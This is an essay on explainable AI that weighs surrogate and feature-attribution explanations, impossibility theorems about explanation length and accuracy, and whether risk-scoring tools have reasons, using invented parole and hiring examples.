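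A list of reasons isn't enough either, because Herbert also has to know how strong each reason is and how it affects the others. In one version of the story, April's mother bribed Yale to admit her. Because of the bribe, the system stops counting April's degree in her favour, and it also treats the bribe as evidence that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who has few scruples, also disregards the degree, but he thinks the bribe shows that April has rich and useful connections. Suppose he is given only a counterfactual explanation, that the system would have recommended April if her mother hadn't paid the bribe. He can't tell whether the bribe cancelled the value of the degree, counted against April directly, or both. He needs to know because he agrees with the system about the degree but not about her character.

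This requirement would repair Zerilli's parole example. If the explanation included the fact that a serious offence outweighs good behaviour, we could predict the network's decision about the well-behaved 30-year-old. The requirement also better explains what psychological vocabulary adds. Herbert already thinks about candidates in terms of reasons for and against them, so an explanation in the same form lets him compare the system's reasons with his own one by one. A plain list of weighted rules could contain the same information, but he would have to translate it into reasons himself.

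Baum and colleagues ask for more fidelity than Zerilli does. They want the explanation to cite information that actually contributed to the recommendation, not confabulated reasons. Yet they think the reasons inside a neural network may be inaccessible, or too complicated for anyone to grasp. They suggest building a simpler system that gives much the same recommendations in similar cases, as LIME does, and explaining that system's reasons instead. Rudin's objection to surrogates applies here too. If the simpler system rejected April for her lack of experience while the original rejected her for her postcode, Herbert would wrongly believe he was making an informed decision. Baum and colleagues leave other problems open, including how to choose which of a system's many reasons to mention.

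### What people fill in for themselves

Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, start with how people interpret explanations. Psychologists have found that people readily attribute mental states to things that don't have them, including simple shapes moving on a screen. Computer science students also do this with AI systems. So a person may attribute a belief to an AI system even if the explanation never mentions one.

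According to Jacovi and colleagues, people understand behaviour by combining four kinds of information. Their example is a self-driving car that hits a wall. Debris on its camera made it misread a 20 km/h speed sign as 50 km/h, so it drove too fast, hit a bump it couldn't detect, and left the road.

- The internal representation is how the car took the world to be: it "thought" the limit was 50.
- The representation causes are the things that made it think so, namely the sign, the camera and the debris.
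- The external causes affected the result without affecting what the car thought. The bump is one.
- The contrast case is what would have happened otherwise. With a clean camera, the car would have read the sign correctly.

When an explanation omits one of these, people tend to guess it, and if they guess wrong, the system's behavior will later surprise them. Jacovi and colleagues examined several common explanation methods and found that each omits at least one part.

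| Method | What it gives | What people have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Showing similar training examples | A contrast case | Which similarity mattered, and how the model represents it |
| Marking influential words or pixels, as LIME does | A cause of the representation | What the model took the marked part to mean, and often what it is being contrasted with |
| Finding a human concept, such as "whiskers", in a network's internal activity | The internal representation | What in the image caused it, and what the alternative was |
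| Generating an explanation in ordinary language | The internal representation | What caused it, and what the alternative was |

Suppose a method marks the word "Mexican" in the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!", which a model has classified as positive. One reader may assume that the model cares about the country and would react differently to "Indian", while another may assume that it cares about the kind of food and would react differently to "fish". The explanation supports both guesses. Similarly, if a method reports that a network detected whiskers in a picture of a cat, people will assume that the network reacted to the cat's whiskers, when it may have reacted to blades of grass.

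The same analysis applies to the wolf classifier. LIME marked the snowy parts of the photographs, and Zerilli attributed to the classifier the belief that snow indicates a wolf. But Ribeiro and colleagues report that it predicted "wolf" for pictures with snow or a light background at the bottom. Someone who accepted Zerilli's version would expect the classifier to recognise a husky on pale sand, and might well be wrong. "It reacts to a pale area at the bottom" is just as short and probably predicts better, although it sounds much less like a belief.

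Jacovi and colleagues agree with Zerilli that an explanation can succeed without being completely faithful to the model's process. They call it successful if it gives the listener a coherent picture of the system, meaning one that further observations don't contradict. This test is stricter when people make more observations. In the prison where age and wing always match, a prisoner's mistaken picture would stay coherent until somebody moved to another wing. That is one reason they want people to be able to question a system repeatedly, changing the supposed causes and seeing what happens.

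They are warier than Zerilli about the psychological habit itself, which they describe as a bias that can make explanations less useful. They say designers can accommodate it, correct it by describing the system's abilities accurately, or try to remove it by making clear that the system has no mind. Their analysis is also about a fictional listener, so it identifies mistakes that people could make with each kind of explanation, but not how often real users make them.

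## What a simple explanation of a complex model must get wrong

Rudin and Zerilli agree that a short explanation of an opaque model will usually be imperfect. Rudin concludes that courts should stop using such models, while Zerilli thinks people can often accept the imperfection. Who is right depends partly on how much a short explanation has to get wrong, which several researchers have tried to settle with mathematical proofs. The proofs rule out perfect short explanations of complex models, but they leave more room for good ones than some of the papers suggest.

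### The shortest program

To prove that a simple explanation must lose accuracy, we need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on taste. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. A string of a million zeros is simple because a one-line program can print it. A million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list of results. The choice of programming language makes little difference, because a translator of fixed length can turn programs in one language into programs in another. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity, but mathematicians can still prove theorems about it.

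Rao treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates f. If explanations may be at most k bits long, the explanation error is

ε(k) = the smallest error E(f, g) among all g with K(g) ≤ k,

where K(g) is the Kolmogorov complexity of g. The error can be an average over some distribution of inputs or the worst error on any input. A longer limit can only reduce it or leave it the same.

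Rao's central result is that the error reaches zero only when k reaches K(f), the complexity of the model's function f, measured as the length of the shortest program that computes it. If a shorter program gave the same output as the model for every input, it would also compute f, which contradicts the definition of K(f). Any explanation simpler than f must therefore give a different output from the model for at least one input. Rudin's argument that a perfect surrogate could replace its model has the same structure.

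The theorem applies to the function a model computes, regardless of how the model computes it. A network with a million weights might compute the same function as a three-line program, which would then be a perfect explanation of the network in Rao's sense. The theorem also requires the explanation to match the model on every possible input. Rao extends it to average error, but the extension fails if some inputs never occur. Suppose the invented scorer, which flags anyone who has three or more convictions or is under 25, had an extra clause about people over 130. An explanation without that clause would be shorter and would still match the scorer for every living person.

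A short explanation of a complex function doesn't have to contain a falsehood either, because it can leave cases out. Rao's g must give an output for every input, whereas "being under 25 is enough to be flagged" is correct for people under 25 and doesn't cover anyone else. A short explanation must contain errors only if it is presented as covering every case.

### How large the error has to be

A prisoner wouldn't worry much about an explanation that was wrong about one input in a billion. Rao has further theorems about the size of the error, but some are incorrect as stated.

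Rao considers a table of yes-or-no outputs filled in by coin tosses, and states that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the entries. The proof counts the short programs that could serve as explanations and estimates how likely each is to fit the table, which works only for programs up to about 18 percent of the table's length. Standard results about data compression show that the claim is false just above that length, because a program about a fifth as long as a large table can get three quarters of the entries right. A random table is the hardest case because it has no pattern, so models trained on real data should allow explanations that are more accurate for their length.

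Another theorem concerns smooth models, whose outputs change by at most L when the inputs change by one unit. Rao explains such a model by dividing the space of inputs into a grid and giving one output for each cell. If each input runs from 0 to 1, L is 1 and the allowed error is 0.1, the explanation of a model with two inputs needs 8 × 8 = 64 cells. For a model with 80 inputs, like Zerilli's parole network, it needs 45⁸⁰ cells, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

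That number is the length of one kind of explanation, and other kinds may be much shorter. At 32 bits each, the network's 1,364 weights take up about 44,000 bits, and a printout of them is an explanation with no error. Rao also states a minimum error for explanations of smooth models, which is supposed to show that the difficulty doesn't come from the grid. A model that gives everyone the same score is a counterexample, because it is smooth and a single number explains it. Some smooth models with many inputs are that hard to explain, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a given parole tool is one of them.

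### Explaining one case at a time

Rao also compares explanations of a whole model with explanations of its behaviour near one input. For a given limit on length, the best local explanation never has a larger worst-case error than the best global one, because anyone can use the global explanation locally. The local error can also be smaller, as the invented scorer shows. "It flags everyone" is exactly right for people under 25, and "it flags people with three or more convictions" is exactly right for everyone else. Each is shorter than the full rule, but a prisoner has to know which one applies, and adding that gives the full rule again.

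Rao goes further and argues that local explanations stay short even for fairly large neighbourhoods, which would justify methods like LIME. The proof describes a program that looks up the right output for each part of the neighbourhood, but it doesn't count the space needed to store those outputs. The argument works only when the neighbourhood is so small that the output barely changes inside it. The explanation is then a single number, which amounts to telling a prisoner that people almost exactly like them get the same score. An explanation with so little information can easily have almost no error, but it wouldn't count as an explanation on Buijsman's definition, because it covers nobody with a different outcome.

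### Models with long outputs

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider how well the model performs, which Rao's central theorem leaves out. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold: the model works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is completely faithful, and people can understand that explanation. They assume only that an explanation must be reasonably short for people to understand it, without trying to define understanding, so they need only prove that the explanation must be long when the other three conditions hold.

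They define the other conditions as follows:

- An explanation is completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the model gives to each possible output.
- Performance is log perplexity, −log Q(y|x), where Q(y|x) is the probability that the model gives to the correct output y for the input x. Lower is better. A model that gives the correct output a probability of one eighth has a log perplexity of 3 bits.
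- The complexity of the environment is C(y|x), the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input.

Their theorem states that, on average over inputs and correct outputs,

log perplexity + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the environment,

apart from a constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

Anyone who has a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's probabilities and give shorter code words to likelier outputs. The code word for the correct output then takes about −log Q(y|x) bits. The inequality holds because the explanation and this code word are enough to produce the correct output, so together they can't be shorter than the shortest program that produces it.

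Suppose the shortest program for a good answer to some question is 1,000 bits long, and the model's log perplexity is 200 bits. If we ignore the constant, a completely faithful explanation of how the model responds to that question needs at least about 780 bits, or some 110 characters of plain text, which anyone could read. The theorem rules out readable explanations only if the complexity of good answers, minus the model's log perplexity, is much greater than this. Suzuki and Wang admit that there is little hope of calculating the complexity of a real environment. They hypothesize that no short program could do what large language models do, and point out that nothing generated text well enough before those models arrived. This is plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

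The theorem implies almost nothing about the decisions that interest Zerilli. A parole tool outputs "flag" or "no flag", and a very short program can print either, so C(y|x) is close to zero however hard it is to predict crime. By Suzuki and Wang's definition, "the probability of a flag is 0.7" is a completely faithful explanation of the tool's behaviour for one prisoner, though no prisoner would be satisfied with it. The theorem matters more for systems that write essays or draw pictures, while Rao's simpler result is the relevant one for risk scores.

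Both theorems concern a model's outputs, and an explanation can match every output while misdescribing the process that produces it. For example, the full rule for the invented scorer also predicts every output of a second scorer that follows a different procedure, adding up points. Suzuki and Wang reply that their result also applies to the process if we count the model's internal states as part of its output. That is correct, but the explanation must then reproduce those states as well, so a short and accurate description of only the important steps would not qualify.

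A model's description can also be short without being understandable. Suzuki and Wang calculate that a language model with seven billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 56 billion bits. Someone reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so finishing would take 14 years. At the same speed, they could read the 44,000 bits of Zerilli's parole network in about six minutes, but they would not understand the network any better afterwards.

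Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should stop trying to explain AI behaviour completely faithfully and should explain only the parts that matter for a given use. The proof that perfection is impossible doesn't show whether an explanation could be right 99 percent of the time, and they leave partial faithfulness to future work. They also note, as an exception, that if a surrogate performs well enough, people can use it instead of the original model, and its explanation can then be completely faithful. This is close to what Rudin recommends.

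### Questions that feature scores can't answer

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves a limit on methods that explain a model's output by giving each input feature a score. The theorems cover methods whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and whose scores for a sum of two models equal the sums of the scores for each. SHAP and integrated gradients are two such methods. For reasonably flexible classes of models, such as neural networks, these scores can be no better than random guessing for answering some questions about how a model behaves.

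The invented scorer illustrates how this can happen. A 22-year-old with four convictions gets the same feature scores whether the rule joins its two clauses with "or" or with "and". If a court overturns the convictions, the "or" scorer still flags this person but the "and" scorer doesn't, so someone who has seen only the feature scores can't tell whether the court's decision will help. Running the scorer once on the corrected record would settle it. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model repeatedly to find out.

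### Accuracy, simplicity and relevance

If no explanation can be perfect, somebody has to choose among imperfect ones. David Watson and Luciano Floridi's *The Explanation Game* (2021) describes this as a game in which two players cooperate, through questions and answers, to find the best explanations of a prediction. The explanations should be accurate, simple and relevant to the person who asked. An explanation is ruled out if another is at least as good on all three criteria and better on at least one. The remaining explanations form what economists call a Pareto frontier.

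For a 22-year-old with one conviction, the candidates might look like this:

| Explanation | People it predicts correctly, out of 100 | Clauses | Does it tell this person why the scorer flagged them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 25, or three or more convictions | 100 | 2 | Yes, with a clause they don't need |
| Three or more convictions | 90 | 1 | No |
| Under 25 | 70 | 1 | Yes |

If we judged explanations only by accuracy and simplicity, we would reject "under 25", since "three or more convictions" is just as short and gives correct predictions for more people. "Under 25" stays on the frontier because it is relevant to this person. The choice among explanations on the frontier depends on how much accuracy the person would give up for a shorter or more relevant one.

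The game makes such choices explicit, which helps when people argue about whether an explanation is "good" without saying what it is good for. But it only gives a false explanation a lower accuracy score, and a prisoner might reasonably object that some falsehoods are worse than others. For example, "three or more convictions" predicts 90 people correctly but gives this person a reason that doesn't apply to them.

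### Falsehoods that help people understand

Many philosophers have held that an explanation must be true. Páez (2019) points out in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that otherwise the old theory that burning things give off phlogiston would count as a genuine explanation. He thinks explanations of opaque models can't meet this condition, so he proposes that researchers aim for understanding, which is compatible with some falsehood. A subway map, for example, shows the wrong distances between stations and the wrong positions for tunnels, which makes it easier for passengers to find their way. But it has to show the right lines, stations and interchanges.

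Páez overstates how hard it is to learn the truth about a neural network's internal causes. He argues that nobody can trace the network's decisions to particular causes inside it, partly because training involves randomness. But the weights are fixed once training ends, and researchers can experiment on them. Researchers who traced the curve detectors in an image classifier found true things about its internal causes. Páez's proposal is still useful for the many cases where nobody has done that work.

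It also needs a way to separate harmless falsehoods from harmful ones. Páez discusses a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, in which someone doesn't understand why their house burned down because they blame vandals when the real cause was faulty wiring. Páez compares them with an engineer who uses Newton's physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be strange to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse. The theory gives almost exactly the right forces for a bridge, whereas the homeowner has the wrong cause and might buy better locks instead of calling an electrician.

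Páez requires surrogate models to be as faithful as possible and "absolutely transparent about their limitations". The second requirement is hard to meet. If a parole office explains the invented scorer by saying that it flags people with three or more convictions, the office would have to add that this explanation fails for people under 25. Anyone who hears both statements is close to knowing the full rule. A complete list of a surrogate's exceptions can restore all the complexity the surrogate was meant to remove, and nobody has such a list for a large network.

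### Explanations as scientific models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, develops the comparison with science further. He is answering critics who call the output of methods like LIME a rationalization. Boris Babic and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2021 that such explanations are "fool's gold" that leave people with a false impression of understanding. Fleisher reconstructs the objection in three steps:

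1. The surrogate computes a different function from the original model.
2. The surrogate sometimes gives different outputs from the original.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide much understanding.

He accepts the first two steps and rejects the third, because successful scientific models have both defects. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It treats the molecules as if they didn't interact, which is false, and its predictions are only roughly right even under favourable conditions. Students who learn it still come to understand something about gases. To explain why vampire bats share food with hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the population is infinite and the bats reproduce asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would hide the pattern the biologists care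 about, that sharing is beneficial in the long run.

Philosophers call deliberate falsehoods of this kind idealizations. Fleisher describes three things that idealizations do and argues that LIME's falsehoods do them too. First, idealizations make a model simple enough to understand, as LIME does by fitting a linear formula. Second, they flag factors that make no real difference by setting them to an obviously false value such as zero, much as LIME greys out the parts of an image that hardly matter. Third, they draw attention to one causal pattern among many. LIME does this by concentrating on small changes to the input, which are often the changes that a loan applicant could make.

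Fleisher treats these three features as evidence, not proof, that an explanation is good, and only alongside ordinary signs of success, such as accurate predictions. He says it is trivial to invent a simple model that is plainly false. His comparison is weakest on flagging. A physicist who sees a formula without molecular interactions knows that real molecules interact, and knows roughly when that matters. But a loan applicant who sees a score of zero for income can't tell whether income made no difference or LIME left it out to keep the explanation short. In the earlier example of a 22-year-old with four convictions, LIME's scores for age and convictions both approach zero as the neighbourhood shrinks. The scorer uses only these two facts, but this person could easily conclude that it ignores both.

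Fleisher accepts that current methods have serious problems. LIME and SHAP sometimes identify different features as most important to the same decision, and people can manipulate some methods with specially designed inputs. He says successful uses may be relatively rare at the moment. He concludes only that false explanations can provide understanding in principle. That answers anyone who treats Rudin's "explanations must be wrong" as decisive, but it doesn't support any particular explanation that a bank or a court might give.

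### Telling an idealization from a deception

Emily Sullivan, in *SIDEs* (2024), uses the same comparison with science to ask how to tell a successful idealization from a deceptive explanation. Scientists accept a falsehood in a model when they have reasons to think it serves the model's purpose and know something about where it breaks down, not merely because it simplifies. Sullivan proposes evaluating explanation methods by this standard. She judges that leading feature-importance methods and counterfactual explanations both fall short as idealizations, though she suggests ways to improve them. Her view is compatible with Fleisher's, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever offers the explanation.

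Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, use the history of scurvy to illustrate what could meet that burden. Their main interest is in scientists who use AI to learn about the world, but they want explanations of AI systems to meet the same standard. In the eighteenth century, the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons helped sailors with scurvy, and the British navy later issued a daily ration. The remedy then kept failing for more than a century, because suppliers boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. "Citrus juice cures scurvy" fitted Lind's results but wrongly predicted that boiled juice would work. The discovery of vitamin C explained both the successes and the failures.

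So it isn't enough for an explanation to fit the data that suggested it. Boge and Mosig want it to predict something that rival explanations don't. They use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

(P(H given E) − P(H given not-E)) / (P(H given E) + P(H given not-E)).

The value is close to 1 if H explains E very well, 0 if E is irrelevant to H, and close to −1 if H would have explained the absence of E. A good way to test two rival explanations is to look for evidence that scores near 1 for one and near −1 for the other.

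They also describe how particle physicists tested what a neural network had learned. The physicists had trained it to pick out signals from background data. Adding quantities derived from physical laws hardly improved the network, but its performance collapsed when they removed the information about those quantities from the data. The network had evidently learned this information from the original data, though the experiment didn't show how it stored or used it. Researchers can therefore learn which information a model relies on without knowing the steps of its computation.

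### "Because you are black"

In Rudin's COMPAS example, a surrogate model includes race as a factor, although COMPAS itself may use only facts correlated with race. This is a hard case for anyone who tolerates false explanations. Nobody outside the company knows the COMPAS formula, so an invented case is easier to check.

Suppose a court uses a tool that flags anyone with three or more previous arrests and receives no information about race. Of the 100 defendants, 50 are black and 50 are white. Because police patrol black neighbourhoods more heavily, 40 of the black defendants have three or more arrests, compared with 10 of the white defendants. Somebody explains the tool by saying it flags black people.

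We can test this explanation on the real defendants, and then on imaginary twins who have the same records but belong to the other race. The tool receives the same information about each defendant and their twin, so it gives both the same result.

| Defendant | People | Tool's result for defendant and twin | Race explanation predicts for defendant | Race explanation predicts for twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
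| Black, three or more arrests | 40 | flag | flag | no flag |
| Black, fewer arrests | 10 | no flag | flag | no flag |
| White, three or more arrests | 10 | flag | no flag | flag |
| White, fewer arrests | 40 | no flag | no flag | flag |
| Correct predictions | | | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 |

The race explanation is short and easy to understand. It predicts the tool's results much better than chance for the real defendants, but far worse than chance for the twins. We can use Boge and Mosig's measure to calculate how decisive the twins are. Suppose we initially think the tool is equally likely to use race or arrests. To allow for mistakes in the test, suppose also that twins have a 95 percent chance of matching results if the tool uses arrests and a 5 percent chance if it uses race. Matching results then raise the probability of the arrest explanation from 0.5 to 0.95, and different results would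 have lowered it to 0.05. The measure is 0.9 for the arrest explanation and −0.9 for the race explanation.

The race explanation names the wrong cause, as does the belief that vandals started the fire. Fleisher tolerates idealization, but he would reject this explanation too. He says that when a lender tells an applicant that their income was too low, "it had better be true that this is what drove the decision". An explanation may therefore simplify how the tool weighs a defendant's record, but it must not replace the record with something else.

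The tool does flag black defendants four times as often as white ones, and a court needs that fact to judge whether the tool burdens one group more than another. But it would be false to tell a defendant that the tool flagged them because of their race. A black defendant with three arrests who believed this would challenge the tool for using race, when the better challenge is that arrest counts partly reflect where the police patrol. This supports Sullivan's point that we can judge a distortion only if we know what the explanation is for.

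The twins can't resolve every version of the problem. Two networks might both receive a defendant's district, school and name. One uses them to estimate the defendant's race and bases the score on the estimate. The other combines the same facts without forming such an estimate, yet gives every possible person the same score as the first. No test of outputs could distinguish them. "Because you are black" would be much closer to the truth about the first network than about the second, and only someone who examined the networks' internal activity could find that out. A court that wants to know whether the tool singled people out by race might care a great deal about the difference, though a defendant who just wants a lower score has no reason to.

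### Which kind of fidelity Zerilli gives up

Zerilli allows an explanation to be "highly idealized" if it reliably tracks what the system does. He gives up process fidelity but still demands output fidelity, so he disagrees with Rudin less than it first appears.

Her complaint that a surrogate is wrong in a tenth of cases is about outputs, and by his own standard he has to take it seriously. He can also reject the race explanation, because he wants people to be able to predict what a system will do with inputs it hasn't encountered, and the twins are such inputs. Elsewhere he asks only whether the stated factors would let us predict the same outcome "if events were replayed". The race explanation passes this weaker test for the 40 black defendants with three or more arrests, because a replay changes nothing about them and the tool flags them again. To reject the explanation, he needs the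 stronger test, in which somebody changes one fact at a time.

Rudin and Zerilli still disagree about models that produce the same outputs in different ways, like the two networks that handle race differently. Zerilli would accept the same explanation for both, while Rudin would want a model whose workings anyone can follow.

They also differ over how much testing an explanation needs. With 80 yes-or-no inputs there are 2⁸⁰ possible records, so testers can try only a small sample and have to guess which changes matter. Anyone can find out whether a list of three rules mentions race by reading it. The tests also require access to the model. If the model is a secret commercial tool, neither a prisoner nor their experts can check whether an explanation meets Zerilli's condition unless a court lets them run the tool on altered records.

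## Whether machines have reasons and owe them as people do

Even if a court let a prisoner's experts run a risk tool on altered records until they had a short explanation that predicted every score, they might not have found the tool's reasons. Zerilli, like Baum and colleagues, thinks that an explanation of a model's output can give the model's reasons, much as officials give reasons for their decisions. Zerilli also thinks that courts shouldn't demand more of a machine than of an official, whose mind is opaque too. These claims are separate, because even if a risk tool has no reasons, the people who run it might owe a prisoner no better explanation than an official would.

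### Graff's objection

Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that Zerilli and Baum et al. are mistaken about reasons. The argument concerns motivating reasons, which Babic et al. illustrate with the example of John, who thinks he may have a blood-borne disease. He can't be bothered to see a doctor, so he donates blood, knowing that the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His motivating reason is that donating will tell him whether he has the disease. It isn't a good reason, because a doctor could have tested him without putting anyone else at risk.

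Philosophers explain what makes this John's reason in two main ways. On causal and dispositional accounts, it is his reason because of his mental states. His wish to know and his belief about the test caused him to donate, or they dispose him to act in certain ways, such as staying at home if he hears that the service no longer tests blood. On interpretative accounts, it is his reason because it makes sense of what he did, by showing why donating seemed worthwhile to him.

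Graff argues that neither account fits opaque models. Something inside John pushes him towards the blood van, but he also treats the free test as counting in favour of going. Graff calls this a normative attitude, and it is unclear how a model's causal or dispositional states could amount to one. The invented scorer is disposed to flag anyone under 25, and being under 25 causes the flag. But a smoke alarm is also disposed to go off when there is smoke, and few people would call the smoke the alarm's reason for going off.

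Interpretative accounts don't require any particular state inside the agent, but they may still be hard for a machine to satisfy. Graff points out that they require the explanation to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought something mattered. If someone asks why John didn't go to his doctor, we can answer that he was lazy, a human failing everyone recognises. If someone asks why the scorer counts youth against a prisoner, we can reply that young people reoffended more often in the past, or that the prison service wants to prevent crime. The first reply explains where the rule came from and the second gives the prison service's concern, but neither gives a reason for flagging anyone from the scorer's own perspective.

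A more faithful explanation wouldn't answer the objection. We know everything about how the invented scorer works, yet the objection applies to it at least as well as to a neural network. Graff concludes that we should treat the results of XAI methods as causal explanations, and warns that talk of reasons could create false expectations and lead people to rely on a system too much.

Graff's dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons* (2026), goes further and argues that AI systems have no moral reasons, now or in the foreseeable future, because they don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared human activities that give words their meaning. But it also proposes a formal model in which reasons are the premises of rules that have exceptions and numerical weights, and it sketches how a computer could learn the weights as a neural network does. Graff thinks that systems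 may be able to respond properly to morally important facts in limited domains, even without reasons of their own.

### How Zerilli and Baum and colleagues could reply

They could reply that they never claimed what Graff is asking for. Baum and colleagues define a system's motivating reason as a piece of information with a certain role in producing its output, and Zerilli attributes beliefs to networks only by analogy. They could also defend saying "reason" rather than "cause", since many causes of an output are not reasons even in Baum and colleagues' sense. A power cut can cause a hiring system to recommend nobody, but it isn't information that counted for or against any candidate. Information about a candidate's degree does count for or against them, with a certain strength, and other information can cancel it, as the news of a bribe did in their example. So "reason" can name something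 narrower than a cause without implying an attitude. This seems to me their best reply to the first half of the objection, although it keeps the word "reason" by making it mean less than it does when we talk about John.

In *The Reasons of AI Systems*, the philosopher Eva Schmidt, Baum and colleagues defend the bolder position that it can be fitting to explain a system's outputs by its practical reasons and even its reasoning. They start from the observation that people use AI systems because the systems serve them well. One could continue the argument by asking why a system works well. A model that picks out the patients who need treatment must respond, directly or indirectly, to facts that count in favour of treating them. "It recommended treatment because the patient's kidneys were failing" then explains both the recommendation and why the hospital uses the model.

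An argument of this kind partly meets the second half of Graff's objection, because it shows the recommendation in a positive light, though from the hospital's perspective rather than the model's. The argument is also weakest where people most need explanations. The wolf classifier worked only when the background happened to match the animal, and COMPAS was often wrong. Someone who acts on a bad reason still acts for a reason, so an argument from success has to be extended to failures before it applies to prisoners who suspect a mistake.

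Schmidt is cautious about how much machines have in common with human agents. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt*, Schmidt and Steffen (2025) discuss Helen Steward's view that human actions exercise "two-way powers", which an agent can use or not use. Someone at an open fridge can take the apple juice or leave it, whereas a struck glass simply breaks. Schmidt finds it plausible that current AI systems lack such powers. If that is right, and only things with two-way powers can act for reasons, then risk tools can't. However, a risk score resembles a judgement more than an action. Someone who sees wet streets and concludes that it has rained may be unable to conclude anything else, but the wet streets are still their reason for thinking so.

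Other researchers look for reasons inside the network. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) uses a mathematical theory of reasons to interpret individual neurons as supporting propositions, such as that an image shows a particular digit. It presents this as a first step in a programme proposed by the philosopher David Chalmers, who wants researchers to describe AI systems by the propositions that make up their goals and their models of the world. Chalmers has said that no broad and reliable techniques for this exist yet. The method could make claims about a network's reasons much more precise. But a neuron's activity can be evidence for a proposition without the network taking it to count in favour of anything, just as a tree's rings are evidence of its age without the tree taking them as a reason.

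*Artificial Persons* (2026) makes a stronger claim about language models, which it says already show considerable competence with moral and other norms. It cites experiments in which researchers changed a model's behaviour by changing its internal activity, and suggests that if we can determine when a system isn't acting from a given reason, we can determine when it is. That doesn't follow, because the twins in the court example, who had the same records but the opposite race, could show that a tool wasn't flagging people because of their race without showing that it treated arrests as a reason rather than merely responding to them. Language models may be better candidates for having reasons than risk tools, since they can at least produce answers to the further questions Graff has in mind, though those answers may not be true of the model.

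This dispute matters little to most prisoners, because "your age was the tool's reason" and "your age caused the score" allow the same appeal. But the first wording may mislead a prisoner, since giving a reason normally suggests that somebody considered the matter, could defend the reason, and will apply it in the next case, and none of this is true of a risk tool.

### Are people just as opaque?

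Zerilli first defended parity in 2019, with Alistair Knott, James Maclaurin and Colin Gavaghan. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* argues that people may hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Officials justify their actions at the level of practical reason, the ordinary weighing of considerations for and against them. The paper concludes that decision tools should have to meet no higher standard, and that explanations like those of Dennett's intentional stance are preferable to accounts of a tool's "architectural innards".

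The psychological part of the case is that people often decide by hunches, are often wrong about their own motives, and hide this from themselves by inventing reasons afterwards. In an experiment well known in this debate, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give each person the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch and sincerely gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

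Babic and colleagues claim that a judge's opinion, too, may not reveal what caused the decision. They cite a 2011 study by Shai Danziger and colleagues, which found that Israeli judges ruled in favour of about 65 percent of parole applicants at the start of a session, hardly any at the end, and about 65 percent again after a food break. None of the rulings gave the time since the last food break as a reason. Critics replied that the order of the cases wasn't random, and that prisoners without lawyers tended to come last before a break, so hunger may explain much less of the pattern than it seems to.

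Peters (2022) thinks, in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, that supporters of parity draw too strong a conclusion from such evidence. People may often be mistaken about their motives, but it doesn't follow that human decisions are never more transparent than a machine's. The photograph experiment also doesn't show that participants would have been wrong about the reasons for their original choice, because nobody asked them for those reasons.

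### Reasons as commitments

Peters's main argument is about what happens after people give a reason. When Johansson's participants chose between the same two faces again, they tended to pick the one they had defended, not the one they had originally preferred. In another experiment, researchers asked people to rate a policy statement and then led some of them to believe they had supported the opposite view. Many accepted that view as their own and explained why they held it. A week later they still tended to hold the new view, especially if they had given reasons for it.

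According to Peters, this happens because saying why you did something is partly a commitment. Other people will expect you to act on the reason you gave and will criticise you if you don't. Suppose an officer denies a prisoner parole because he was surly, but sincerely says it was because he broke prison rules. The next applicant broke the same rules but is charming. If the officer feels bound by what she said, she will refuse him too, and her stated reason will be true of the second decision even though it was false of the first.

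LIME explains a model but can't change it to fit the explanation, so a wrong explanation stays wrong until a person finds the error. Peters imagines a tool that uses ethnicity to predict reoffending, and an explanation that cites age instead because the two are correlated in the records. People who see the explanation may trust it because they are used to officials who try to live up to the reasons they give. This example makes Graff's warning about false expectations more specific.

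The argument helps the second applicant more than the first, who has to appeal against a decision whose stated reason was false. Peters supports his claim that people generally live up to their stated reasons by observing that others seldom accuse them of inconsistency. That is weak evidence about parole, because a prisoner sees one decision and is unlikely to notice if the officer treated someone else differently. Peters limits his conclusion to some human decisions, especially in fields such as medicine and law where colleagues check one another. He says he knows of no study that has compared how well the two kinds of explanation predict.

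An institution could also make the commitment that the software can't. A prison service might announce that its tool relies on age and convictions, test whether it does, and promise to replace it if it doesn't. Peters objects that forcing an opaque model to fit a simple explanation would sacrifice the accuracy that was the reason for using it. Some services might accept that loss, just as they accept that officials must follow rules that sometimes give the wrong answer.

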